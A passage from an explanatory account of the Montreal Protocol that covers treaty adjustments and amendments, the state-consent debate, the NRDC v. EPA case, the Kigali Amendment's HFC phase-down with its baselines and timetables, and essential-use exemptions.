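Five of the seven rounds took place in the treaty's first eleven years. The parties have not tightened a limit by adjustment since 2007, and the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting, which adopted 22 decisions, mentions no adjustment. The most likely reason is that little was left to tighten, since by 2007 the parties had set an end date for almost every listed chemical. They could now use adjustments to tighten the HFC limits adopted in 2016, but have not done so yet.

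### The 2007 acceleration for HCFCs

HCFCs destroy less ozone than CFCs, and many companies adopted them as replacements. The parties tightened the rules on HCFCs in stages. The London Amendment called them "transitional substances" and required parties only to report data on them. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 set limits for developed countries. In 1995 the parties set a very relaxed timetable for Article 5 parties, with no limit until 2016, then a freeze at the 2015 level, then zero in 2040.

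Under this timetable, the more HCFCs a developing country used in 2015, the more it could use in each of the next 24 years. So a factory owner choosing equipment in 2005 had little reason to avoid HCFCs.

In September 2007 the parties replaced the timetable with *Decision XIX/6*, which set the baseline for Article 5 parties at the average of their 2009 and 2010 levels and moved the freeze to 2013. It also moved the end date from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment after that. Developed countries accepted a deeper cut in 2010 than they had agreed to before. Because the new baseline years were in the future, a country could still raise its baseline by using more HCFCs, but only for about three years instead of eight.

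The change was meant to protect the climate as well as the ozone layer. HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and the most powerful warm the climate around 2,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The Federated States of Micronesia, a country of low-lying islands in the Pacific, helped start the campaign for an earlier phase-out, which Argentina, Brazil, the European Union and the United States supported. A week after the decision, President George W. Bush praised it for the greenhouse gas emissions it would prevent.

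Article 2(9) requires the parties to base adjustments on the assessments, but it does not say that protecting ozone must be their only motive. The preamble has also described the parties as conscious of the "potential climatic effects" of these chemicals since 1987. The climate argument for adjusting HCFC limits was probably easy to accept because HCFCs also deplete ozone, so nobody had to decide whether climate benefits alone would have justified the adjustment.

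The parties could not use an adjustment to limit HFCs, the chemicals that companies were likely to use next, because HFCs were not on the protocol's list. Phasing out HCFCs faster probably increased demand for HFCs. Controlling them required an amendment, which the parties did not agree on until 2016.

### The 2018 adjustment loosened a limit

Clause (a) of Article 2(9) allows "adjustments and reductions", so the parties can also relax a limit. In Quito in 2018 they did.

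The HCFC phase-out in developed countries was due to reach its final stage in 2020. From then until 2030, a party could consume 0.5% of its baseline each year, but only to service refrigerators and air conditioners that already existed. TEAP reported in 2018 that a few other users would still need HCFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* gives that report as a reason for the change. The adjustment let parties use their remaining allowance for three more purposes:

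- servicing fire-protection equipment that existed on 1 January 2020
- solvents for making rocket engines
- medical aerosols for treating burns

The adjustment added the same three uses for Article 5 parties for the period after 2030. It did not raise the 0.5% allowance, so the new uses count toward the same limit as the old one. But it also allowed the parties to approve further production or consumption for uses they agree are essential, with no numerical limit on the amount. TEAP had cited laboratory work as one such need.

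This was a minor change in tonnage, but it was not a formality. The parties encouraged the development of alternatives for rocket engines and burns, and asked TEAP to report in 2023 and 2027 on alternatives and remaining stocks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018) records that the co-chairs named adjustments among the week's tough issues.

Article 2(9) requires the same notice period and votes to loosen a limit as to tighten one. Governments may accept a strict limit more readily if they know they can correct a mistake. Without this flexibility, a country that couldn't get a burns treatment would have had to go without it or break the treaty. But the same flexibility would allow a determined majority to undo a phase-out. The treaty's protections against that are the practice of consensus and Article 2(11), which lets any party keep stricter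 rules of its own.

### Amendments: adding a chemical

The parties can add a chemical to the list or remove one under Article 2(10), following the amendment procedure in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention. They again aim for consensus and can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if that fails. Each state then decides whether to ratify it.

The 1987 text could be read to mean that adding a chemical did not require ratification, because it said that a decision to add one would take effect once two thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that paragraph but still let changes to existing limits take effect automatically.

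The difference in speed is clearest in 1997, when the parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting and the UN sent out a single notice for both. The adjustments came into force on 5 June 1998 without further action. The amendment needed ratification by at least twenty parties and could not take effect before January 1999. It came into force in November 1999, but only for states that had ratified it. For states that ratified later, it took effect ninety days after ratification.

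The parties adopted four amendments between 1990 and 1999:

| Amendment | What it added | In force |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund; the new voting rule | 1992 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide | 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports; a ban on trade in methyl bromide with states outside the Copenhagen Amendment | 1999 |
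| Beijing, 1999 | Bromochloromethane; further controls on HCFCs | 2002 |

The London package contained both an amendment and an adjustment, but the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* notes that "only the amendment needs to be approved". The adjustment had already bound the Community for nine months. The Council also urged member states to finish their own ratifications by the end of December, since some of the amendment's provisions would work only if all of them joined.

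Persuading every party to ratify the amendments was slow. The Ozone Secretariat lists decisions on ratification from every Meeting of the Parties between 1991 and 1995. By November 2018, all 197 parties at the time had ratified all four amendments. That was 28 years after the London amendment and 19 after the Beijing amendment, although most states had ratified long before.

In the meantime, states had different obligations, because an amendment binds only the states that consent to it. A country could be required to phase out the five original CFCs completely but have no obligation to limit carbon tetrachloride, which also destroys ozone. The treaty's trade rules and its fund gave latecomers reasons to ratify, so we cannot tell from the record how many states would have joined without them.

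### Does an adjustment bind states without their consent?

A government that ratified the 1987 text agreed to halve its CFC consumption. By March 1991 it was required to phase out CFCs by 2000, and its parliament might never have discussed the change. Article 2(9) does not limit how much an adjustment can require. The Protocol also forbids reservations, so a state could not exempt itself from the adjustment clause when it joined.

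Elsewhere in the treaty, the parties used a milder method that lets a party opt out by objecting. Under the London text, the parties draw up a list of products containing CFCs, and those that have not objected to the list must ban imports of the listed products from states outside the treaty. A party cannot opt out of the limits on the chemicals themselves by objecting.

Lawyers have debated this kind of power for decades. Fitzmaurice (2023) traces it to the period after the 1972 Stockholm conference, when members of new environmental treaties created regular conferences of the parties (COPs) to run the agreements more flexibly. Jutta Brunnée's article *COPing with Consent* (2002), a standard reference in the debate, examines what happens to state consent when such conferences make rules. In *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, Scott concludes that several innovations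 in these treaties stretch the traditional rules without departing much from the principle of consent.

The usual defence is that states consented in advance by ratifying the Protocol, which included Article 2(9) and its conditions. The parties can adjust only the limits on listed chemicals, and they must base the changes on assessments, give six months' notice and have the support of both groups of countries. Advance consent is a good justification for who may change the limits and how, but a weaker one for the size of the changes, because a state that agreed to a procedure in 1987 couldn't know what it would require in 2007.

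Consensus is the second defence. If the parties have never outvoted anyone on an adjustment, then no government has had one imposed over its stated objection. But a government has to attend to object, and the adjustment adopted in Quito in 2018 bound all 197 parties, though only 144 sent representatives. That adjustment gave states more freedom, so the absent ones had little reason to complain. A stricter limit could also bind absent states, and small countries with few officials would be the most likely to miss the debate.

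Pavel (2025), in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, questions the objection's premise that consent is valuable because it protects sovereignty and expresses the will of states. The ozone case supports these doubts, because when a state refuses a limit on CFCs, its emissions thin the ozone layer over people who had no say in the refusal. If most of those affected want the limit, it isn't obvious that the refusing state's consent should count for more than theirs.

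### NRDC v. EPA

Consensus protects governments but gives legislatures little protection, because the delegates who agree to an adjustment are usually officials or ministers. In many countries, only the legislature can make law. A US court considered this problem in a case about methyl bromide.

Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, apart from "critical uses" that the parties approve. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also told each country to take account of its available stocks and to apply conditions from an earlier decision, such as taking all feasible steps to reduce the need for the gas. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC),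 a campaign group, sued, arguing that the agency had broken the parties' decisions by ignoring large stocks.

The D.C. Circuit at first dismissed NRDC's case because it thought the risk to the group's members was trivial. On rehearing, the judges considered the risk over a lifetime instead of a single year. Estimates of the lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer ranged from 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 200,000, which implied two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. The court let the case proceed on that basis, but NRDC lost on the merits.

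The court held that the parties' decisions are not "law" under the US Clean Air Act and that federal courts can't enforce them. It thought any other answer would raise a constitutional problem, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or let that body amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges compared the case to a treaty between the United States, France and Germany to save fuel. If officials from the three countries later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, they said, nobody would think that American law had changed. They concluded that the parties' decisions were political commitments, to be enforced by negotiation.

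Commentators took up the constitutional point at once. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that everyone seemed "pretty taken" with it, and asked in its title whether such decisions are only political commitments. They may be more than that, because a state can owe an obligation under international law that its own courts will not enforce, and the ruling concerned only enforcement in domestic courts.

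The case did not decide the status of adjustments. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had treated adjustments differently. When Congress put the Protocol into US law in 1990, it defined the treaty to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto". An American official applying a tighter limit could therefore cite an act of Congress. The court's worry about handing over lawmaking power could still apply, because Congress was accepting changes it had not yet seen. The judges avoided that question by reading the statute narrowly.

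Congress has also withdrawn such advance acceptance. After the parties agreed in 1997 to an earlier end date for methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998, and to be no stricter. If the parties had later chosen an earlier date still, the United States would have been bound by it under international law, but that provision would not have let the EPA carry it out. An adjustment works as intended only if a country's own law lets the limit change with the treaty.

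A state that can't accept an adjustment can only withdraw from the treaty. Article 19 allows a party to do so, with a year's notice, once it has been subject to the original CFC limits for four years. In the rounds of 1990, 1995, 1997 and 2018, adjustments took effect seven to nine months after adoption, so a party that gave notice on the day of the vote would still have been bound by the new limit for a few months. This would rarely have mattered, because the parties usually set the first new cut a year or more ahead. A larger deterrent is that a departing state would lose the treaty's benefits and face its restrictions on trade with non-parties.

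## How the Kigali Amendment brought in hydrofluorocarbons

In October 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to add 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Protocol's list. They were the first chemicals on the list that do not deplete ozone. Companies had adopted HFCs because the treaty was phasing out the chemicals they used before, so the amendment partly corrected a side effect of the parties' earlier decisions.

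### How HFCs spread

HFCs contain hydrogen, fluorine and carbon, but not chlorine, the element that makes CFCs and HCFCs destroy ozone. Manufacturers brought them to market in the early 1990s, and air conditioning and refrigeration account for more than 80% of their use, according to the legal scholar du Toit's *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (2023).

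Many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Whether switching to them increased warming depends on the gas they replaced. In cars and refrigerators, HFC-134a replaced CFC-12. The treaty's annexes give CFC-12 a global warming potential (GWP) of 10,900 and HFC-134a a GWP of 1,430, so the switch cut the warming from each tonne by 87%. Many older air conditioners use HCFC-22, which has a GWP of 1,810. A common replacement is R-410A, a mixture of equal parts HFC-32 and HFC-125, whose GWP works out at about 2,090. That switch helped the ozone layer but raised the warming from each tonne by about 15%.

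The larger problem was that HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016, fast enough to double every five to seven years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) attributes this growth to the replacement of CFCs and HCFCs and to the increasing number of cooling appliances. The treaty is responsible only for the first of these, since people in hot countries would have bought more air conditioners whatever gas the machines used.

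### Six years before negotiations began

In 2008, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which brought the methyl bromide lawsuit, was among the first to propose controlling HFCs under the Protocol, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, made the first formal proposal, which appears in UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009). Eight more small island states soon co-sponsored it. The United States, Canada and Mexico then submitted their own proposal.

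At the parties' meeting in November 2009, China, India and several Arab countries objected to discussing HFCs under the Protocol at all, and the North American sponsors withdrew their text, according to IISD (2009), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. At the Bali meeting two years later, India, China, Argentina and others blocked a contact group, the smaller forum in which delegates bargain over wording. The parties spent several years arguing about whether to create one.

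Supporters could have tried to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but it would not have bound countries that refused to ratify it, and the opponents included countries where HFC use was likely to grow most. Because supporters needed their consent, the opponents could delay the talks without defending any particular limit.

They objected partly to the forum, which this section discusses later, and partly on practical grounds. Governments of very hot countries doubted that the alternatives would work in their climate. Others wanted assurance that donors would pay for the switch, or feared that a few companies would control the replacement technology.

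Opposition weakened gradually. In June 2013 the presidents of the United States and China agreed to work together on phasing down HFCs. In 2015 the 54 countries of the African group joined the supporters, according to IGSD (2016), an institute that campaigned for the amendment. India and the European Union also put forward their own proposals. India's had a much slower schedule than the others, but it moved the argument from whether to control HFCs to when. In Dubai that November, the parties agreed to negotiate an amendment in 2016.

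### What a later start would cost

Before the Kigali meeting, the parties asked their technology panel, TEAP, to compare the four proposals. The panel estimated how much each would reduce emissions by 2050 and how much it would cost the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay for compliance in developing countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) gives the results, shown here in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

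| Proposal | Avoided by developed countries | Avoided by Article 5 parties | Cost to the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 10.7 | 75.9 | $3.4–5.3 billion |
| Island states | 12.5 | 74.9 | $4.6–7.0 billion |
| European Union | 11.5 | 53.3 | $5.6–8.5 billion |
| India | 10.0 | 26.1 | $9.3–14.2 billion |

The proposals differed almost entirely in their dates for developing countries (Article 5 parties), where the gap between the strongest and weakest was about 50 billion tonnes. The slowest proposal was also the most expensive, presumably because companies would install more HFC equipment in the meantime, which the Fund would later have to pay to convert.

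These estimates were rough. TEAP told delegates that HFC use was hard to forecast, and its estimates included the cost of converting factories but not expenses such as training. Saudi Arabia and several other countries asked for an estimate of the full cost. But the estimates for the proposals were so far apart that it was hard to treat the dates as a minor concession.

### The bargain in Kigali

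In July 2016 India wanted its baseline to be its HFC use in 2028–2030, with a freeze in 2031. China proposed baseline years between 2019 and 2025 and a freeze in 2025 or 2026, while Latin American and Pacific island countries were ready to freeze in 2021, according to the Shakti Foundation's *Agreement reached HFC phasedown Kigali*. By September, donors had offered about $80 million to help developing countries start early.

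Progress in Kigali was slow that week, and by Thursday night many delegates had lost hope. More than 40 ministers attended, so negotiators could no longer delay by saying they had to consult their capitals. On Friday the US secretary of state, John Kerry, held two rounds of talks with India's environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave. Dialogue Earth's *Coolants that warm Earth on way out finally* reported that the United States accepted two timetables for developing countries after the talks.

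India accepted a baseline of 2024–2026, four years earlier than it had wanted, and agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons by 85% by 2047. In return, developed countries agreed to cut theirs by 70% by 2029 and 85% by 2036, according to Down To Earth's *Differentiated and legally binding*. The Indian magazine judged that the agreement protected India's economic interests, but India had also moved its freeze three years earlier.

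Other countries made concessions too. African, Latin American and island states wanted an earlier start for everyone but accepted 2024 for most developing countries so that there would be only two groups. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred 2025 and asked the meeting to record their view but did not block the agreement. Among the developed countries, Russia and four of its neighbours obtained a gentler start.

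The parties adopted the amendment at 6:54 a.m. on Saturday 15 October. Agreement probably became possible once everyone accepted that there would be limits, because negotiators could then give different countries different dates. They had no comparable way to compromise over whether HFCs belonged in the treaty. Delegates credited trust within what they call the "ozone family". That may have helped, but it explains less, because the same group had failed to agree for seven years.

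### Can an ozone treaty control gases that spare ozone?

In the final session, Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, said that HFCs fall outside the Protocol's mandate because they do not destroy ozone. The preamble gives this objection some support, since it describes the aim as eliminating substances that deplete the ozone layer.

Supporters of the amendment relied on the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention. Article 2 commits its parties to cooperate in "harmonizing appropriate policies" on activities that cause harm by modifying the ozone layer (text published by the Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025). The Convention's definition of "adverse effects" includes changes in climate. The Ozone Secretariat gives a similar justification and adds that changes in climate affect the ozone layer. Du Toit explains that greenhouse gases can cool the stratosphere,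 which encourages the polar clouds that are critical to forming the ozone hole.

This reading of the text is strained. The Convention covers harm from changes to the ozone layer, whereas HFCs warm the climate directly. The link through a colder stratosphere is real, but it also applies to carbon dioxide, so if it were enough, the parties to an ozone treaty could set limits for coal-fired power stations.

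A simpler argument is that states can widen their own treaty, because Article 2(10) of the Protocol lets the parties add "any substances" to the list and the new limits bind only states that ratify them.

Whether the Protocol had a mandate to cover HFCs still mattered for institutions that all the parties share, such as the Multilateral Fund. Russia also proposed making contributions to the Fund for HFC work voluntary. The European Union replied that this would undermine the agreement, since many countries had made funding a condition of their support. Russia dropped the proposal once the chair agreed that the meeting's report would include Russia's objections. By then most governments considered the legal question closed. In Dubai the year before, the parties had agreed that the Protocol had jurisdiction over HFCs and was the most practical place to reduce them, according to Legal Planet's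 *A Gift from the Montreal Protocol Parties to the Climate Convention* (2015).

### The rival claim of the climate convention

India and some Gulf states had argued that HFCs belonged under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose 1997 Kyoto Protocol already covered them. But Kyoto's limits applied only to developed countries, and Carbon Brief's *Why a UN climate deal on HFCs matters* calls their effect on HFCs negligible. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries would have binding limits too. The dispute over which treaty to use was therefore partly about whether developing countries should accept such limits, which may be why it lasted so long.

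Supporters replied that, in practice, controls on production suited these gases better than controls on emissions. As with CFCs, officials can count what a limited number of factories make more easily than what leaks from millions of appliances. Substitutes already existed for many uses, and the Protocol's experts and fund had dealt with the same industries for decades.

The parties kept HFCs under both the Montreal Protocol and the UNFCCC. Important UNFCCC commitments cover only greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", so a government could have argued that it no longer had to count HFCs under the UNFCCC once the Montreal Protocol controlled them. To prevent this, the amendment states that it is not intended to exempt HFCs from commitments under the UNFCCC or the Kyoto Protocol.

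The choice of forum may also have protected the HFC limits from changes in climate politics. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but in October of that year Kaur and colleagues still listed it among the countries that had ratified the Kigali Amendment. This is only one case, and American manufacturers had supported the amendment, so the forum may not be the only reason.

### Counting in carbon dioxide equivalent

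For earlier chemicals, a party multiplies each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential. For HFCs the result would be zero, so the amendment uses global warming potentials instead, which gives a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of R-410A, of which half is HFC-32 (GWP 675) and half is HFC-125 (GWP 3,500):

(500 × 675) + (500 × 3,500) = 2,087,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

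If its companies switch to 1,000 tonnes of pure HFC-32, the total falls to 675,000, a cut of 68%, though they use as much HFC as before. This is one reason the parties could agree to large percentage cuts. It also helps explain why Kigali set a phase-down, which ends at a low permitted level, rather than a phase-out, since some equipment can keep using the less potent HFCs.

The GWPs are written into the annexes, and scientists have since revised several of them. The treaty gives HFC-143a a value of 4,470, whereas du Toit cites a newer figure of 5,080. On the newer figure, the treaty undercounts the warming from that gas by about 12%. It slightly overcounts the warming from HFC-134a. The parties can change the values by adjustment but have not yet done so. Frequent revisions would make the accounts more accurate, but fixed values let a company planning a factory know how a gas will count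 towards its country's limit.

Delegates considered 22 chemicals and listed 18. They left out three hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants with little direct warming effect that were intended to replace HFCs. At China's request, they also removed HFC-161 because of its very low global warming potential (GWP). HFC-23, mainly a by-product of making other chemicals, is in a separate group. Factories must destroy it as far as practicable.

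### Baselines and timetables

A country's HFC baseline includes part of its HCFC baseline, because some of its companies were still using HCFCs during the baseline years and were likely to need HFCs once HCFCs were phased out. If the baseline had included only HFCs, a country that had been slow to stop using HCFCs would have had a very tight limit on HFCs.

Take a country whose HFC consumption averaged 100 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide equivalent in its baseline years, and whose HCFC baseline was 40 Mt. On the main timetable for developed countries, it adds 15% of the HCFC figure:

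100 + (0.15 × 40) = 106 Mt.

Its limit was 90% of its baseline in 2019–2023, or 95.4 Mt. The limit falls to 63.6 Mt in 2024–2028, 31.8 Mt from 2029, and 15.9 Mt in 2036.

An Article 5 party on the main timetable adds 65%:

100 + (0.65 × 40) = 126 Mt.

This is its limit from 2024 to 2028. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out four timetables, and the table applies the same example to each.

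| | Developed, main | Developed, later | Article 5, main | Article 5, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years averaged for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Baseline in the example | 106 Mt | 110 Mt | 126 Mt | 126 Mt |
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Limit in 2030 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
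| Limit in 2040 | 15% | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The later timetable for developed countries covers Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The later one for Article 5 parties covers Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Protocol had never subdivided developed or developing countries in this way. Its text provides only that the parties "may decide" which countries follow the later timetables. The parties named these 15 in a separate decision at Kigali.

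The early limits for developing countries are loose. The Article 5 party in the example can increase its HFC use by 26% before it reaches its first limit. Its limit falls below its original 100 Mt in 2035 under the main timetable and in 2042 under the later one. Some of the allowed increase is for replacing HCFCs, which these countries must almost entirely phase out by 2030, so not all of the extra HFCs would mean extra warming.

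The later start also has the drawback of allowing more HFC use. From 2028 to 2050, a country on the later Article 5 timetable may use about 22% more HFCs in total than one with the same baseline on the main timetable, and it has no limit from 2024 through 2027.

As with HCFCs in 2007, the parties set baseline years for developing countries that were still in the future, so a country could raise its later limit by using more HFCs during those years. The baseline years were four to ten years away in Kigali, compared with two or three in 2007, which gave governments more time to prepare and companies more time to build up a market in HFCs.

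### An exemption for very hot countries

Air conditioners work harder in extreme heat, and in 2016 the Gulf states doubted that equipment using alternative gases would perform well enough. The parties therefore created an exemption for countries where the peak monthly average temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year, averaged over ten consecutive years.

The exemption covers only listed types of equipment for which no suitable alternative exists. It starts when a country's first HFC limit takes effect and lasts four years, though the parties can extend it. A country must notify the Secretariat at least a year ahead and report the exempt amounts separately. While a use is exempt, the Multilateral Fund will not pay to convert it, so governments have some reason not to claim more than they need.

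TEAP reviews the alternatives every four years and can recommend adding or removing types of equipment. This is a sensible way to handle a technical doubt that may be temporary. The parties did not have to settle in 2016 whether the Gulf states were right, and they avoided granting a permanent exception based on the equipment then on sale.

### Ratification and first results

The amendment needed 20 ratifications to come into force and received them more than a year before the planned date of 1 January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it. According to allAfrica, the parties that had not ratified it include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

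Five of the 15 countries with later timetables have not joined, compared with 17 of the other 183 parties. The concessions secured consensus in Kigali but have not yet brought in every country that received them. War, sanctions and weak administration may explain some of these cases. Other countries may be waiting, since one whose limit begins in 2028 has little reason to hurry. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan ratified only in September and October 2025, according to the entry for *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

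The Ozone Secretariat reported in October 2026 that almost all parties had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In Article 5 parties, they began to fall in 2023, a year before those parties' first limits took effect.

For developed countries, this is substantial evidence that the limits work, since most had to reduce their HFC use to 60% of the baseline in 2024. For developing countries, meeting the first target is weaker evidence, because the limit left many of them room to grow. The last baseline year for most developing countries was 2022, so if companies bought extra HFCs while that could still raise their country's limit, this would explain why purchases fell in 2023. Companies may equally have been switching to gases that cause less warming before the controls began, and a year or two of totals is too little to tell these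 explanations apart.

As with CFCs, emissions will fall later than consumption, so the 2024 figures show that less HFC is entering use, but not yet how much less is reaching the air.

### How much warming the amendment avoids

Accounts of the amendment usually say that it will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Researchers calculate such figures by estimating how much warming HFCs would cause without the amendment and subtracting the warming expected with it. The warming expected with the amendment is small and fairly predictable if countries comply. Most of the uncertainty is in the estimate without it, which depends on how many people would buy air conditioners over the rest of the century and which gases they would use.

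Projections of the emissions avoided differ widely. Shortly before Kigali, IGSD's *HFC Primer* (2016) estimated that fast action could prevent 100 to 200 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. The Ozone Secretariat now estimates more than 80 billion. But both give up to 0.5°C as the warming avoided by 2100.

The Secretariat's own figures are also hard to reconcile. It says that without the amendment, yearly emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. If they rose in a straight line, they would total about 86 billion tonnes over those 30 years. Avoiding more than 80 billion of that would leave less than 6 billion for the whole world, although most developing countries had no limit until 2024. The yearly figures and the estimate of avoided emissions probably come from different projections.

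The estimate for 2100 is even more sensitive to these assumptions. HFC-134a, the most abundant HFC, stays in the air for about 14 years, so most of what is emitted in the 2030s will be gone by 2100. Warming in 2100 therefore depends mainly on emissions in the decades just before it, which are the hardest to predict. For the same reason, the Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid only 0.1°C by mid-century.

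The amendment's estimated effect also depends on whether the baseline includes existing national policies. In 2022 the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and colleagues estimated that HFCs would add 0.28–0.44°C of warming by 2100 with no controls, 0.14–0.31°C with the national policies that already existed apart from the amendment, and about 0.04°C if countries also complied with the amendment. On these figures, the amendment avoids roughly 0.24–0.40°C compared with no controls, but only 0.10–0.27°C compared with existing national policies.

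The first comparison overstates the amendment's effect by including rules that some governments would have adopted anyway, while the second understates it by excluding rules that governments adopted partly because they expected an international limit. The true effect is probably between the two, which is still large for gases that account for about 2% of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

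The Secretariat also says that the benefit could reach about 1°C if cooling equipment becomes more efficient at the same time. The potential is real, because most emissions from cooling come from generating the electricity it uses. But the amendment does not require efficient equipment. In Kigali the parties only asked TEAP to review opportunities to improve efficiency, so it would be wrong to credit the treaty with the additional half degree.

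### The United States

Congress legislated on HFCs before the United States ratified the amendment. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to cut production and consumption to 15% of the baseline by 2036. The EPA does this by giving producers and importers a limited number of allowances each year. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022, with the support of more than 20 Republicans.

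Passing the statute first made ratification easier, because senators were voting on an international commitment that matched existing American law. Because the cuts are in the statute, the EPA cannot cancel them by itself, and they do not depend on American courts treating the parties' decisions as law, which was the difficulty in the methyl bromide case.

The agency has more freedom over the separate rules on which gases new equipment may contain. In 2025 it proposed to relax some of these rules and give several industries more time to comply. Looser equipment rules would not raise the national limit, so companies would have to share the same shrinking supply among more machines that need it.

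If the parties tightened the HFC limits by adjustment, the new limits would bind the United States internationally but would not automatically change the schedule in the act. The act allows the EPA to adopt a faster schedule, but only after someone petitions for it.

### Calls for a faster schedule

Some governments wanted faster cuts from the beginning. On the morning the parties adopted the amendment, Micronesia announced a declaration calling for early action, from 2021 if possible, and several countries supported it at once. Kaur and colleagues now want governments to consider speeding up the transition and financing it better. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, Rwanda's environment minister called for stronger implementation.

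The case for tighter limits is strongest for developing countries, whose early limits are the loosest. Air conditioners installed now will need gas for years, so a later cut would have to cover more machines. If world consumption has already peaked, a lower limit might also cost less than negotiators assumed in 2016.

But demand for cooling is still growing quickly, and hydrofluorocarbons are hard to replace in some uses. The Ozone Secretariat mentions inhalers, whose new propellants must pass strict safety tests, and fire suppression in aircraft, for which fully viable alternatives do not yet exist. Governments could exempt these uses. Funding is a harder problem, because developing countries are unlikely to accept earlier dates without more money, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on much less for the Fund than TEAP had estimated it would need.

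The deadlines make a quick change unlikely for India, Pakistan and the Gulf states. Their last baseline year is 2026, and they have until the end of September 2027 to report that year's data. Proposals for the parties' 2027 meeting are due six months before it, so a government that wants to see the data first would have to wait for the 2028 meeting. At the usual pace, the new limit would then take effect in 2029, a year after the freeze begins.

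## Why states accept tighter limits: exemptions, money and trade rules

No state has ever withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, although the parties can tighten a member's limits without that member's ratification. Part of the reason is that the parties seek consensus, so a government that attends the meeting can usually block a change it finds intolerable. But that doesn't explain why governments agreed to such strict limits, or why they stayed once they knew the cost. The treaty makes it easier to stay through exemptions and, for developing countries, later deadlines and financial help. It also discourages leaving by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members.

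### Essential uses

The bans on CFCs and halons do not cover production or consumption needed for uses that the parties agree are "essential" (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). In 1992 the parties decided that an essential use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may make or import new material only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and existing stocks can't meet the need.

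A government nominates a use and a tonnage, a TEAP committee reviews the nomination, and the Meeting of the Parties approves an amount for a particular year. If the government still needs the chemical later, it has to apply again.

The main exemption was for asthma inhalers. CFCs propelled the drug out of the can, and manufacturers could not simply switch to another gas because regulators had to approve each reformulated medicine. The parties therefore approved CFCs for inhalers year by year until the mid-2010s, long after the 1996 ban in developed countries. Inhalers used only a small share of all CFCs, but without an exemption governments would have had to delay the ban for everyone or put patients at risk. Allowing exemptions let them set an early date before they knew which uses would be hard to replace.

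Halon-1301, which puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds, may soon test the procedure again. Developed countries stopped producing halons for fire protection in the 1990s, and airlines have relied on recycled stocks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July 2026 TEAP's fire committee told delegates the stocks would run out around 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft designs now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years.

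The aviation industry intends to seek an essential-use exemption. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee expects this to be difficult because demand depends on leaks and accidental discharges. A government would therefore have to justify a tonnage without being able to predict how much would be needed. Airlines also say they will not commit to the leading substitute until they know how regulators will treat PFAS. Their caution is understandable, but the prospect of an exemption also gives them less reason to switch quickly.

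### Critical uses of methyl bromide

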